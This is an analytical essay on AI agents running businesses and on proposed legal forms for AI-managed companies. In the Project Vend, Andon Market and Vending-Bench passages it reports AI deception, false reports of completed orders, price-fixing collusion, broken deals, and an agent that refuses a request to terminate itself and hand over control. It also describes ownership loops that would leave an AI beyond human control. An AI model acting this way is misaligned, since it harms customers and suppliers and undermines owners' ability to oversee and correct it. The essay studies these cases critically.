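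A more likely problem is a board that meets, reads the AI's recommendations and approves all of them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on officers' reports, or on experts they chose with reasonable care. An AI probably isn't an expert in this sense, because the statute refers to a "person", but its advice could reach the board in an officer's report. The protection did not cover the directors in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), who approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the agreement. The court found them grossly negligent.

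Directors might understandably stop questioning a good AI. Suppose that 98 of every 100 proposals it makes are sound, and that the directors catch one of the two bad ones but also wrongly reject about five of the sound ones. Five of their six rejections are then mistakes. The review is still worthwhile if the bad proposal would have cost more than the five good ones would have earned, but directors who see only how often their rejections are wrong may stop rejecting anything. A company could check for this by occasionally adding a deliberately bad proposal to the AI's and seeing whether the board notices.

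The best-known "AI director" is VITAL, a program that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced in May 2014 it had appointed to its board. VITAL analysed data on biotechnology companies, such as their funding, patents and clinical trials, to identify promising or risky investments. News reports described it as having an equal vote, but it was never a director under Hong Kong law, and Dmitry Kaminskiy, who ran the firm, later described its position as observer status. It did not choose executives, supervise anyone or answer to shareholders. The human directors had limited their own power by agreeing not to make an investment unless VITAL's analysis supported it, which gave the program something like a veto for as long as they kept to the agreement. Kaminskiy credited VITAL with keeping the firm out of overhyped projects that would have ruined it, though he had an obvious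 interest in believing so.

Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director in October 2025, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* SKAI votes alongside several human directors, who still do the rest of the board's work.

### Rhee's two tests, and self-driving corporations

Even if the law allowed an AI to manage a company, it might be better to keep the AI as an adviser. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2025), the law professor Robert Rhee argues that AI management is desirable only if it creates more value than using AI as a tool. Rhee thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would meet this condition, and that the law could allow it to manage a company by making it a legal person.

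The result of the test depends on rare disasters, which the company knows least about. As a rough example, suppose the furniture maker's AI recommends decisions and a human board approves them. The board costs $600,000 a year in fees, staff time and delay. Once every ten years, it stops a decision that would have cost $4 million, so its vetoes save an average of $400,000 a year. The company would then gain $200,000 a year by dropping the board and letting the AI manage. If the bad decision would have cost $10 million, the vetoes save $1 million a year and the board is worth keeping.

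The owners may also have the wrong incentive. If the company has only $3 million in assets, limited liability means that a $10 million disaster costs them at most $3 million, or $300,000 a year on average. They would save money by removing the board, while outsiders would bear up to $7 million of the loss. Rhee worries about such costs to outsiders and would allow AI managers only in private firms that aren't corporations, partly because corporations have larger effects on society. But the legal form of a business is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since a limited liability company can own a chemical plant even though it isn't a corporation in US law.

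Rhee's second test is accountability. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (Rhee, 2026) argues that nobody and nothing should run a firm without being subject to duty and accountability. If an AI can't meet a manager's core legal duty, its skill at making profits doesn't matter. Rhee suggests that owners could write fiduciary duties into a contract with the AI, reserve certain decisions for themselves, monitor it closely, and keep the power to remove it. They would have a reason to monitor it because they could be liable to outsiders themselves.

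These safeguards are not equally useful. An AI can behave exactly as a loyal manager would, but if it owns nothing, a court can't make it pay damages when it fails to. Contractual duties would then mostly help to define when the owners should remove it. Removal protects the company from further losses but doesn't recover past ones. Removal also has to work without the AI's cooperation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, tried out an agent called Vendo with about 25 journalists at Fortune. When one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human, it refused (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). It was arguably right to refuse, since the request came from a stranger.

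John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller considered replacing human directors in *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020). They expect AI to replace people first in "self-driving subsidiaries" with very limited functions. The furniture maker might, for example, set up a subsidiary that only leases delivery vans. Armour and Eidenmüller think corporate law would no longer need to police self-interested human managers. Its main concerns would be the goal that people set for the AI and "algorithmic failure", in which software breaks the law and harms outsiders. They also warn that countries competing to attract companies may be slow to regulate this.

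Rhee disagrees with Armour and Eidenmüller more about how to protect people than about the danger. Rhee wants the AI manager itself to have duties, whereas Armour and Eidenmüller put more weight on public regulation of what the company may do. Public regulation seems more promising for protecting outsiders, who can't write terms into the AI's contract or remove it. Monitoring and removing the AI, as Rhee proposes, is more useful to an owner who fears that it will waste the company's money. Trials with real and simulated businesses have produced both kinds of failure.

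### Project Vend and its AI chief executive

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. For about a month, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the shop. Its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Anthropic reported that Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and priced metal cubes below cost. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For about a day, it also claimed to be human and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

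Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer Claude models, better tools, and additional machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius also got an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets, and Claudius had to get its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also reduced revenue. On some nights, the two AIs sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

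Cash was also a poor check on legal risk. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions the following January at a price fixed in advance, both AIs were ready to agree until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Anthropic notes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. The shops started to make money, but Anthropic gives Cash less credit for this than a rule that Claudius had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and it suspects that Cash may even have been a hindrance.

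Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* then tested a machine in their newsroom and talked it into giving away its entire stock. In one attempt, they forged a document in which the company's board suspended Cash's authority and stopped all for-profit sales. Cash eventually accepted it, and everything became free. A human executive would probably have phoned a director to check, and an AI executive needs some equivalent, such as a code that only the real board can issue.

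In June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that he didn't think humans could do much better than AI at running the office vending machine. Andon Labs benefits from that impression because it now offers the platform behind its AI-run businesses to others, but the improvement since the first month is large. Petersson also admitted that agents still struggle with many requests at once. Vendo recorded orders as complete when it hadn't placed them, then bought everything the night before the event. Those records would have misled a board that relied on them.

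### Misconduct in simulated vending

Andon Labs also runs simulations to repeat tests and see what an AI does under pressure. In Backlund and Petersson's original *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent managed one simulated vending machine. In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and couldn't stock the machine. It wrote to an executive team that didn't exist and announced after about 18 simulated days that the business had closed. When the daily fees continued, it wrote that they were unauthorised.

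Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* entry describes a harder version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, and the model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

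Some models take this literally. In summer 2026, Andon Labs published results from a multiplayer version called the Arena, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Each paid $1.50 per bottle of drink. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. As with the two steel suppliers, a seller that undercuts its rivals by a cent can win most of the customers while charging almost the full price.

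Opus 5 made the most money, with an average final balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It also broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 set up a wholesale business without being told to, and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It falsely told suppliers that it had better offers elsewhere, and it ignored complaints that deserved a refund. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be right, because an AI that behaves well in a general safety test may behave differently when it has competitors and a profit target, so a board would need to test it in the job.

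Misconduct doesn't seem necessary for profit. In an earlier Arena test, GPT-5.5 refunded customers and quoted real prices to suppliers, yet made more money than Claude Opus 4.7, which invented quotes and paid no refunds. But even GPT-5.5 joined price cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that models find ways to justify such conduct to themselves, so an AI's written reasoning may look more innocent than its actions.

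*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and a person who cheats in a computer game may be honest at work. Andon Labs replies that nobody has established whether AI models separate games from reality as reliably as people do. The instruction to do whatever it takes also encourages bad behaviour. But some owners would write something close to "maximise profit", and Delaware doesn't let directors knowingly break the law to increase profit. The victims were mostly competitors, suppliers and customers, which fits Armour and Eidenmüller's concern about outsiders. Claudius, by contrast, gave away its owner's money to please people.

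### Five months at Andon Market

Andon Market, the shop that Luna has run since April 2026, is a harder test because it has rent, staff and walk-in customers. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand and set the opening hours. Soon after the opening, it predicted a profit within three months, but Andon Labs' founders said this was unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

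By mid-September the balance was down to $60,000, and revenue was well below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The store had lost about $8,000 a month, and at that rate its money would run out in spring 2027, with about two years left on the lease, although some of the early spending probably went on setup. The reporter saw no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which a different agent runs, was also losing money in September, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), though the café had passed a Swedish labour inspection.

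Luna's choice of goods may explain some of the loss. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found shelves with two boxes of a knockoff board game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and many candles. Luna has also mismanaged people. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), records that Luna lied about what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported unequal pay. The store has too few employees for a pay gap to establish a pattern of discrimination, but a competent board would have asked for an explanation.

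In August, Luna dismissed a worker for the first time, after the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it kept giving warnings and arranging more training. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff at Andon Labs finally told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The danger in this case was neglect, rather than the ruthlessness people often imagine in machines, and Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

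### From a shop to a boardroom

Luna agreed in an interview with Sherwood News that "de facto CEO" was a good description of its job, and mentioned a board of advisers at Andon Labs. Andon Labs does much of what a board would do. It chose the goal, employs all the staff, reviews dismissals, and stepped in when its manager neglected a problem. The dismissal is therefore better evidence of what a human board adds to an AI executive than of what an AI board could do. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist, which suggests that Luna didn't do all of the executive's work either.

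Running a shop can show whether an AI remembers its commitments, checks its facts and resists people who want free goods. Such failures matter in a boardroom too. But Andon Market has no scattered shareholders who disagree, no takeover offer to judge and no powerful executive to remove. The simulations lack these too. *AutoVend* (2026) surveys newer tests in which agents run online shops, a supermarket or vending machines. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) covers up to four shops that share a warehouse. These are good tests of managing stock and cash, but their main measure of success is money, so an agent could score well while doing many things a board exists to prevent.

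Success in one shop would also be weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose an AI manager causes a ruinous failure once in every 100 years of running a company. A five-month trial would have a 99.6% chance of passing without one. To be 95% confident that failures are no more frequent than this, a researcher would need about 300 company-years with no such failure. Andon Labs' new platform, Pion, could provide that much experience by letting many businesses use AI managers at once. But if all of them ran on the same model, they could share a flaw that appeared only in a recession, and the evidence from one model would only partly apply to the next.

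Trials with established companies would come closer to a board's work. The startup Skyfall AI plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). Petersson has suggested a safer method, in which a large company lets an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one. The furniture maker could do this with its board. Before each meeting, the AI would read the same papers as the directors and record sealed votes on the second factory, the chief executive's pay and the sister's steel contract. Several years later, the company could compare the AI's votes with the directors'. It would know how the directors' decisions had turned out, but where the AI had voted differently, it would mostly have to guess what would have happened.

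## Legal forms for a company run by an AI

A shadow board needs no new law, because human directors still make every decision that counts. But a company run by an AI needs a legal form. Suppose the furniture maker's founder thinks the AI is now good enough at buying steel to run a separate business, Tubing Co, which would buy tubing in bulk and resell it to small workshops. Somebody has to create Tubing Co, own it (or arrange for nobody to own it), sue customers who don't pay, and close it if it fails. Lawyers have designed several ways to divide these jobs between people and the AI.

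### An LLC with no members

In the United States, the founder might be able to do this under existing law. The law professor Shawn Bayern described a method in 2014 and developed it in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). It uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and can arrange most of its affairs in a private contract, the operating agreement. The method has four steps:

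1. The founder files the formation papers and becomes Tubing Co's only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the AI decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any rights needed to run it, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws as a member.

Tubing Co would then have a bank account and a warehouse of steel, but no owner. The AI still wouldn't be a legal person, but it would get most of the practical benefits of being one, because the company would be a legal person and its operating agreement would oblige it to carry out the AI's decisions. Nobody would be entitled to the profits, which would stay in the company or go wherever the AI sent them.

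LLC statutes are written for companies that have members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006, a model law that many states have adopted in some version, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the 90-day rule isn't on the Act's list of rules that an operating agreement can't change, so Bayern concluded that the founder could write an agreement that overrides it. Delaware's ordinary LLC statute is harder to get around, because an LLC there dissolves when its last member leaves unless someone takes over the membership, normally within 90 days. For states that require a member, Bayern suggested setting up two LLCs that own each other, so that each would have a member and no human would own either.

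The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes this way, because the result defeats what legislators evidently intended. Daniel Häusermann later argued that memberless companies run by AI don't exist under current US law. The model act's wording supports them, because it defines an operating agreement as an agreement "of all the members", and once the last member has gone, it's unclear whose agreement it is. Bayern's supporters can answer that the Act binds the company itself to the agreement, not only its members. That seems to me a fair reply about the wording but not about the purpose. Legislators let owners relax the dissolution rules so that a business could survive a death or a quarrel, which is different from letting it operate permanently without owners.

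Even if a court accepted the arrangement, Tubing Co would have trouble suing a workshop over an unpaid bill. An LLC can sue in its own name, and the AI could decide to sue. But US courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer, and under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer represents a company through its "duly authorized constituents", such as its officers and directors. A careful lawyer might decline to represent a company that had no such constituents.

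Closing Tubing Co would be difficult too. Under the 2006 model act, a court can dissolve an LLC whose business has become unlawful or unworkable, but the request normally comes from a member, and Tubing Co has none. The state could still dissolve it for failing to pay its fees or file its annual report. An AI that paid and filed on time might therefore keep the company going indefinitely.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks that Bayern's method works and finds this alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where it helps most to have nobody who can be arrested. Software could also trade and build up wealth through a registered company without anyone realising that it was software. LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this. They often don't know who controls the companies they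 register, a company can move to another jurisdiction with a few filings, and places that compete for registration fees have little reason to be strict. In 2025 the US Treasury added to the problem by exempting domestic companies from a new duty to report their real owners.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay drew nearly the opposite conclusion in their 2023 article in *Science*. They argued that the legal system is readier for AI agents than many people believe, and that putting an AI inside a legal entity could reduce bad behaviour by giving victims and regulators a definite target for legal action. A name and an address do make an honest AI business easier to sue, but a dishonest one can use them to hide who controls it. Legal identity helps outsiders only if it reveals that an AI is in charge and leads to somebody with something to lose, and a memberless LLC does neither. LoPucki may overrate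 the appeal of such LLCs to criminals, though, because they can already hide behind an ordinary shell company with a paid stand-in as its owner. The main advantage of using an AI instead would be that, unlike the stand-in, it can't be arrested and persuaded to testify.

### Getting into Delaware's trial

Nay's later project with Delaware drops the idea of a company without members. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, an AIC always has exactly one member and dissolves if that member disappears. AICs would exist only within a trial programme, which the bill calls a regulatory sandbox, so the founder would have to apply to join it rather than just file papers.

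Only an entity organised in Delaware may apply. A separate chapter of the bill lets an individual be an AIC's member, but that chapter is subject to the sandbox rules, so during the trial the founder would have to own Tubing Co through a company, say Founder LLC. Founder LLC's application must describe what it wants to test, how the public would benefit, what could go wrong for customers and bystanders, and which state laws it wants to be exempt from. Founder LLC must show that it and the AIC have enough capital. The application must also include a plan for ending the test early and a sworn statement that Founder LLC is technically able to terminate the AI.

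An official then has ten business days to review the application and make a recommendation. A committee with ten voting members decides, normally within 30 days of the application. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court all have seats, though they can send substitutes. Six votes are enough to admit a company. A state agency can veto an exemption from any rule it enforces. A rejected applicant can't appeal to a court.

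Giving the Chief Justice a seat is a strange choice because it could create a conflict of interest. The bill sends disputes over an AIC's transactions to the Court of Chancery, a Delaware court that hears business cases without a jury, and that court's decisions can be appealed to the Supreme Court. A Chief Justice who had voted to let Tubing Co into the trial could later face a case about whether the trial had harmed one of the company's customers. The Chief Justice could step aside from that case, or the seat could go to somebody else.

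After admission, Founder LLC would file a short public certificate stating Tubing Co's name, purpose and sole member, and that an AI manages the company. The name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it. Tubing Co would pay an annual tax of $1,000. It would also need a registered agent, a business that receives legal papers on its behalf. The agent must have a real office in Delaware, with a human generally present during working hours.

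The AI would manage Tubing Co's affairs, sign its contracts and decide when to pay profits to Founder LLC. It could not change the company's stated purpose or take the company into banking.

The bill allows an AIC in the sandbox to test its business only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an "entity", a term that excludes individuals. Tubing Co could therefore sell to an incorporated workshop but not to a self-employed carpenter. A shop like Andon Market couldn't take part if it wanted to serve walk-in customers. The draft doesn't make clear whether an AIC may hire a human, since an employee isn't an entity but hiring one may not count as testing the business.

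Before interacting with any counterparty, Tubing Co would have to disclose who owns it, that Delaware doesn't endorse the business, where to complain, and exactly when the test is due to end. It would also have to explain that anyone who does business with it after receiving this notice agrees to settle disputes in the Court of Chancery. An AI asking 200 steel mills for quotes can attach the notice to each request at almost no cost, but disclosing the end date may lead to worse terms. A mill that knows its customer is due to stop trading in fourteen months will probably want payment in advance and won't offer a ten-year contract.

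A test can last up to 24 months, but many would have to be shorter because the sandbox closes 30 months after it opens. A company admitted ten months after the opening would have at most 20 months. The Act expires 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extend it. Under the draft, an AIC has "perpetual duration", and its owner must fulfil or transfer any continuing duties when the test ends. But it is unclear under the draft what happens to an AIC that still owns steel, or owes money for it, on the day the Act expires.

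The draft is addressed to the 153rd General Assembly, but nobody had introduced it by 19 November 2026. That assembly's term has since ended, so a sponsor would have to introduce the draft in the newly elected legislature. Because it imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it.

### Who can sue for an AIC, and how it ends

The sponsors' summary and the text of the bill differ on who controls an AIC's lawsuits. According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, an AIC would sue at the direction of its AI agent. Section 81-204 seems consistent with this, since it gives an AIC the capacity to sue and be sued in its own name, but Section 81-702 allows "only the member" to start or pursue a lawsuit on the AIC's behalf to enforce its rights.

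Suppose a mill sends Tubing Co rusty tubing. The AI can reject the delivery, refuse to pay and negotiate a refund, all of which count as managing the business. If the mill keeps Tubing Co's deposit and stops answering, only Founder LLC can sue. The rule covers claims that *enforce* the AIC's rights, so the AI could probably direct Tubing Co's defence if the mill sued. It is less clear who could bring a counterclaim, which is part of a defence but also enforces the company's rights.

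The bill puts the AI in charge "except as provided in this chapter", and Section 81-702 looks like one of those exceptions, though the drafters may have meant it only to stop outsiders, such as creditors, from suing in an AIC's name. If the sponsors want what their summary describes, they need to add "or the manager". I think the current wording is the better rule. Software that could sue at almost no cost might file thousands of weak claims, and requiring a human to approve each one would modestly hinder that. An owner who found this tiresome could give a law firm standing instructions to collect any debt above a certain size that the AI reported.

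But the rule works badly when the owner has wronged the company. If Founder LLC broke its duty of loyalty by making Tubing Co sell it steel at half price, Tubing Co would have a claim against Founder LLC that only Founder LLC could bring. Creditors can enforce the member's duty to contribute capital, and a court might appoint a receiver to pursue other claims while winding up the company, but a healthy AIC would have no one to bring its claims against its owner.

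The owner of an AIC can close it at any time. A court can dissolve it at the request of a creditor or a state official, for instance because it has acted unlawfully or has had no AI for 30 days. The official who runs the sandbox can order it to dissolve if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a test is harmful to the state or its residents. Founder LLC could appeal that order only to the committee. The AIC also dissolves if its member goes bankrupt, even if the AIC is profitable.

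The AI is much easier to replace than the owner. If Tubing Co's AI stopped working, Founder LLC would have to run the business itself and appoint another AI within 30 days. If Founder LLC disappeared, its legal representative "may" wind up Tubing Co but doesn't have to, so a mill waiting for payment might need to ask a court for a receiver. Dissolving a company doesn't switch off its AI, which could keep ordering steel if its passwords still worked, even though the company no longer had the power to do new business. The applicant's sworn ability to terminate the AI therefore matters as much as any rule on dissolution.

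The draft blocks Bayern's memberless company, but it may leave a version of his loop open. An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, yet nothing in the draft expressly stops Tubing Co from buying Founder LLC. Tubing Co would then own its own owner, and the public register wouldn't change. If Founder LLC's operating agreement also required it to follow the AI's decisions, the AI could make it bring lawsuits too. The committee could end such a test as contrary to public policy, and probably would if it found out. A permanent law would need to require a human at the end of the chain of ownership.

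Some founders would avoid the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An ordinary Delaware LLC can have one human member who routinely does what an AI recommends. It doesn't need a committee's permission, doesn't have to warn its suppliers and has no end date. The AIC's advantages are exemptions from particular state laws, express recognition of the AI as the company's agent, and some extra protection for the owner. The businesses that worry LoPucki would be unlikely to choose a form that puts "Artificial Intelligence Company" in their name.

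### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's bill would let the founder start with far less supervision, though how much the AI could do alone has changed since the government sent the bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, describes two forms of what officials and newspapers call the "non-human corporation". One is an ordinary type of company that does business through AI agents or other autonomous software, doesn't need employees, and must include "Automated" in its name. The other is a new type, the Decentralized Autonomous Operational Company.

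This new type is modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose rules are programs on a blockchain and whose members hold digital tokens instead of shares. Several US states already have statutes for DAOs. Wyoming's original 2021 statute allowed a program to manage an LLC, but the LLC needed at least one member and people had to be able to update the program.

The founder of Tubing Co could set it up as an automated company by signing the founding document electronically, and could be its only shareholder. Delaware's draft requires a company to state its purpose in reasonable detail, whereas an Argentine company that didn't state one could do anything lawful. The Argentine bill would also forbid public registries from issuing rules that restrict what the law allows, so officials couldn't add conditions like those Delaware's committee can attach to each admission.

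The DAO type requires more human involvement, although it sounds more autonomous. A promoter signs the founding document, and the program must ensure that only people or organisations with verified identities can acquire tokens. Article 260 of the bill requires the company's management body to consist of humans, whose appointment and departure are recorded in the public register. Stanciuc reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) that a human legal representative has to act wherever the law requires a person's signature, and that the promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

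The promoter's unlimited liability covers only obligations from the founding period, and it ends once the company is properly registered and has taken those obligations over. A mill that sold Tubing Co steel on credit a year later would have no claim against the promoter on this basis. It could recover only from the company's own assets, unless it showed that one of the human managers had acted dishonestly, abused their powers or broken the law.

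On 19 August 2026 Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) presents this as a reversal and reports that the original bill contained no such requirement. That claim is hard to reconcile with Article 260. The most likely explanation is that the news report treats the two forms as one, and that the change mainly affects ordinary companies with "Automated" in their names, for which the original bill hadn't specified a responsible human.

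Bullrich spoke of concrete, human control, but she also said that the management body should include at least one "persona jurídica" competent to control automated systems. In Spanish legal usage, a *persona jurídica* is a company or other organisation, not a human being. If the final text uses the same term, Tubing Co could name a second automated company as its supervisor, and that company could name a third. As with the similar ownership loop in Delaware, a rule requiring a human at the end of the chain would solve the problem.

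If Tubing Co were a DAO, its lawsuits would probably go through its human representative, and its existence would depend partly on its software. A DAO's main program is the one on the blockchain that contains the company's rules. The bill dissolves the DAO if that program can never run again, if the members permanently lose access to it through no fault of their own, or if somebody changes it so that it no longer identifies them. Replacing the AI model that buys the steel shouldn't end the company, as long as the rules can still run.

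The Senate wasn't due to vote on the bill before the second week of September. Later that month, Pessarini (2026), in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, still described it as a bill and said it would give legal personality to AI. Under the rules for DAOs, however, the legal person is the company, not the software. In July, La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026) had called AI-run companies "semi-autonomous", which is closer to the text than "non-human". The Chamber of Deputies has also published a separate bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, which covers automated companies and DAOs and includes human responsibility in its title.

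### The A-corp and its certificate

The legal forms in Delaware and Argentina both assume that people know which AI is running the company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that this will often be the hardest thing to find out. In its example, a user in 2030 has an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's AI service, and works with a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, others insist that they followed the user's instructions, and nobody can say which agent chose that connection.

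Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links each action by an AI to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another, as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise the one that misbehaved. They think the law will need both, because owners can't watch everything their agents do and a fine works only if it falls on the agent that can change its behaviour. A fine can work on any AI that pursues goals the fine would get in the way of, whether or not the AI is conscious.

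The proposed Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, would own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, like other companies. By law, identifiable humans would have to own it. The owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could use it to make the company do anything the law permits, and could issue narrower permissions to other AIs. A contract, loan application or transfer of property made without the certificate would not count as the A-corp's act.

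This would make it easy to deal with an AI that exceeds its signing limit. Suppose Tubing Co's manager lets a purchasing AI spend up to $1 million on an order, and it tries to spend $3 million. The mill's software would find no valid permission for that amount, so the mill would know before it shipped anything that it had no contract. The parties wouldn't need to argue about what Tubing Co had led the mill to believe. If the permission was valid but the order was a mistake, they would still need the ordinary rules on mistake.

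A thief who obtained the manager's certificate would cause more trouble than one who forged a signature. If the law treated every act with the certificate as valid, the thief could sell Tubing Co's entire stock and the company would bear the loss. If the law made an exception for theft, mills could no longer rely completely on a certificate that passed verification. The law could limit the exception to acts after the company reported the theft to a public register, as banks do with stolen cards. Tubing Co would bear only the losses from before its report.

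The certificate helps less with wrongs than with contracts. An AI that breaks into a defence contractor's network has no reason to attach a certificate to the break-in. If uncertified acts never counted as the company's, Tubing Co's owner would benefit from having anything illegal done without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that AIs need money and computing power to act at all. If AIs could get these only through A-corps, investigators could trace the payment for the computing even when the act had no certificate. That works only if few AIs can operate outside the system, and they accept that voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough.

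The argument about thick identity relies on competition. An AI manager needs its company's money for its own goals, so it will be careful about which other AIs can spend that money. Managers that choose badly will lose the money to AIs with other goals, and their companies will run out of funds and computing power. Most surviving A-corps will be ones whose AIs work towards consistent goals, and these companies will respond to fines even if none of their AIs has obeying the law as a goal.

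This argument has two weak points. First, competition takes time, and companies that fail in the meantime will leave suppliers unpaid. Anthropic's Claudius failed to guard its resources when it gave away inventory and sold metal cubes below cost. Newer models do this less, but the argument holds only if a large majority of AI managers are careful or many companies go bankrupt. Second, competition rewards consistent goals, whether or not they are honest. An A-corp that cheated its suppliers efficiently would also survive, unless courts caught it often enough to make cheating unprofitable. Arbel and colleagues' A-corps would be easier to punish than many anonymous agents, but someone would still have to enforce the law against them.

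Unlike an AIC's AI manager, an A-corp's could presumably decide to sue the mill over the rusty tubing without asking the owner, since it could use the certificate for any lawful act.

### Electronic persons and the company designs compared

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission didn't adopt the idea, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality.

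The company designs achieve many of the practical results of legal personhood for software by making the company the legal person instead. Delaware's draft comes closest in its wording to the old idea of treating software as a person, because it extends the word "person" to an AI agent when referring to an AIC's manager. But the AI can't enforce the operating agreement that binds it, and the draft doesn't let it own anything, so the extended definition does little more than let the provisions on managers cover an AI.

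| | Memberless LLC | Delaware's AIC | Argentina's bill | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who forms it** | A person, who then withdraws | A Delaware entity, after a committee admits it | Founders of an automated company, or a promoter for a DAO | Human owners, who give an AI manager the certificate |
| **Who owns it** | Nobody | One member | Shareholders, or token holders whose identity has been checked | Identifiable humans |
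| **What the AI may do** | Whatever the operating agreement gives it | Manage the business within its stated purpose, except banking; deal only with entities during the trial | Run operations; the DAO type needs human managers, and senators plan to require a responsible person for automated companies | Any lawful act that carries the certificate |
| **Who can start a lawsuit for it** | The AI in principle, if a lawyer will accept its instructions | Only the member | Probably a human representative, at least for a DAO | Presumably the AI manager, using the certificate |
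| **How it ends** | The state dissolves it for missed fees or filings, or a court rejects the arrangement | The member closes it or ceases to exist, or a court or the sandbox's administrator orders it to dissolve | For a DAO, permanent failure of its main program, final loss of access, or a change that stops it identifying members | Badly run ones run out of money and computing power |
| **Status in late 2026** | Disputed reading of existing state laws | Draft, not introduced by 19 November | Still a bill in late September | Academic proposal |

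## Who answers for the harm a firm's AI does

Suppose Tubing Co is an AIC that belongs to Founder LLC. Its AI sells steel tubing to a scaffolding company and says the batch has passed a load test, when no test was done. The buyer pays $200,000 for the tubing before it finds out, then spends another $400,000 replacing the tubing and compensating its own customers. It has lost $600,000 and wants someone to compensate it.

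### From the company to its insurer

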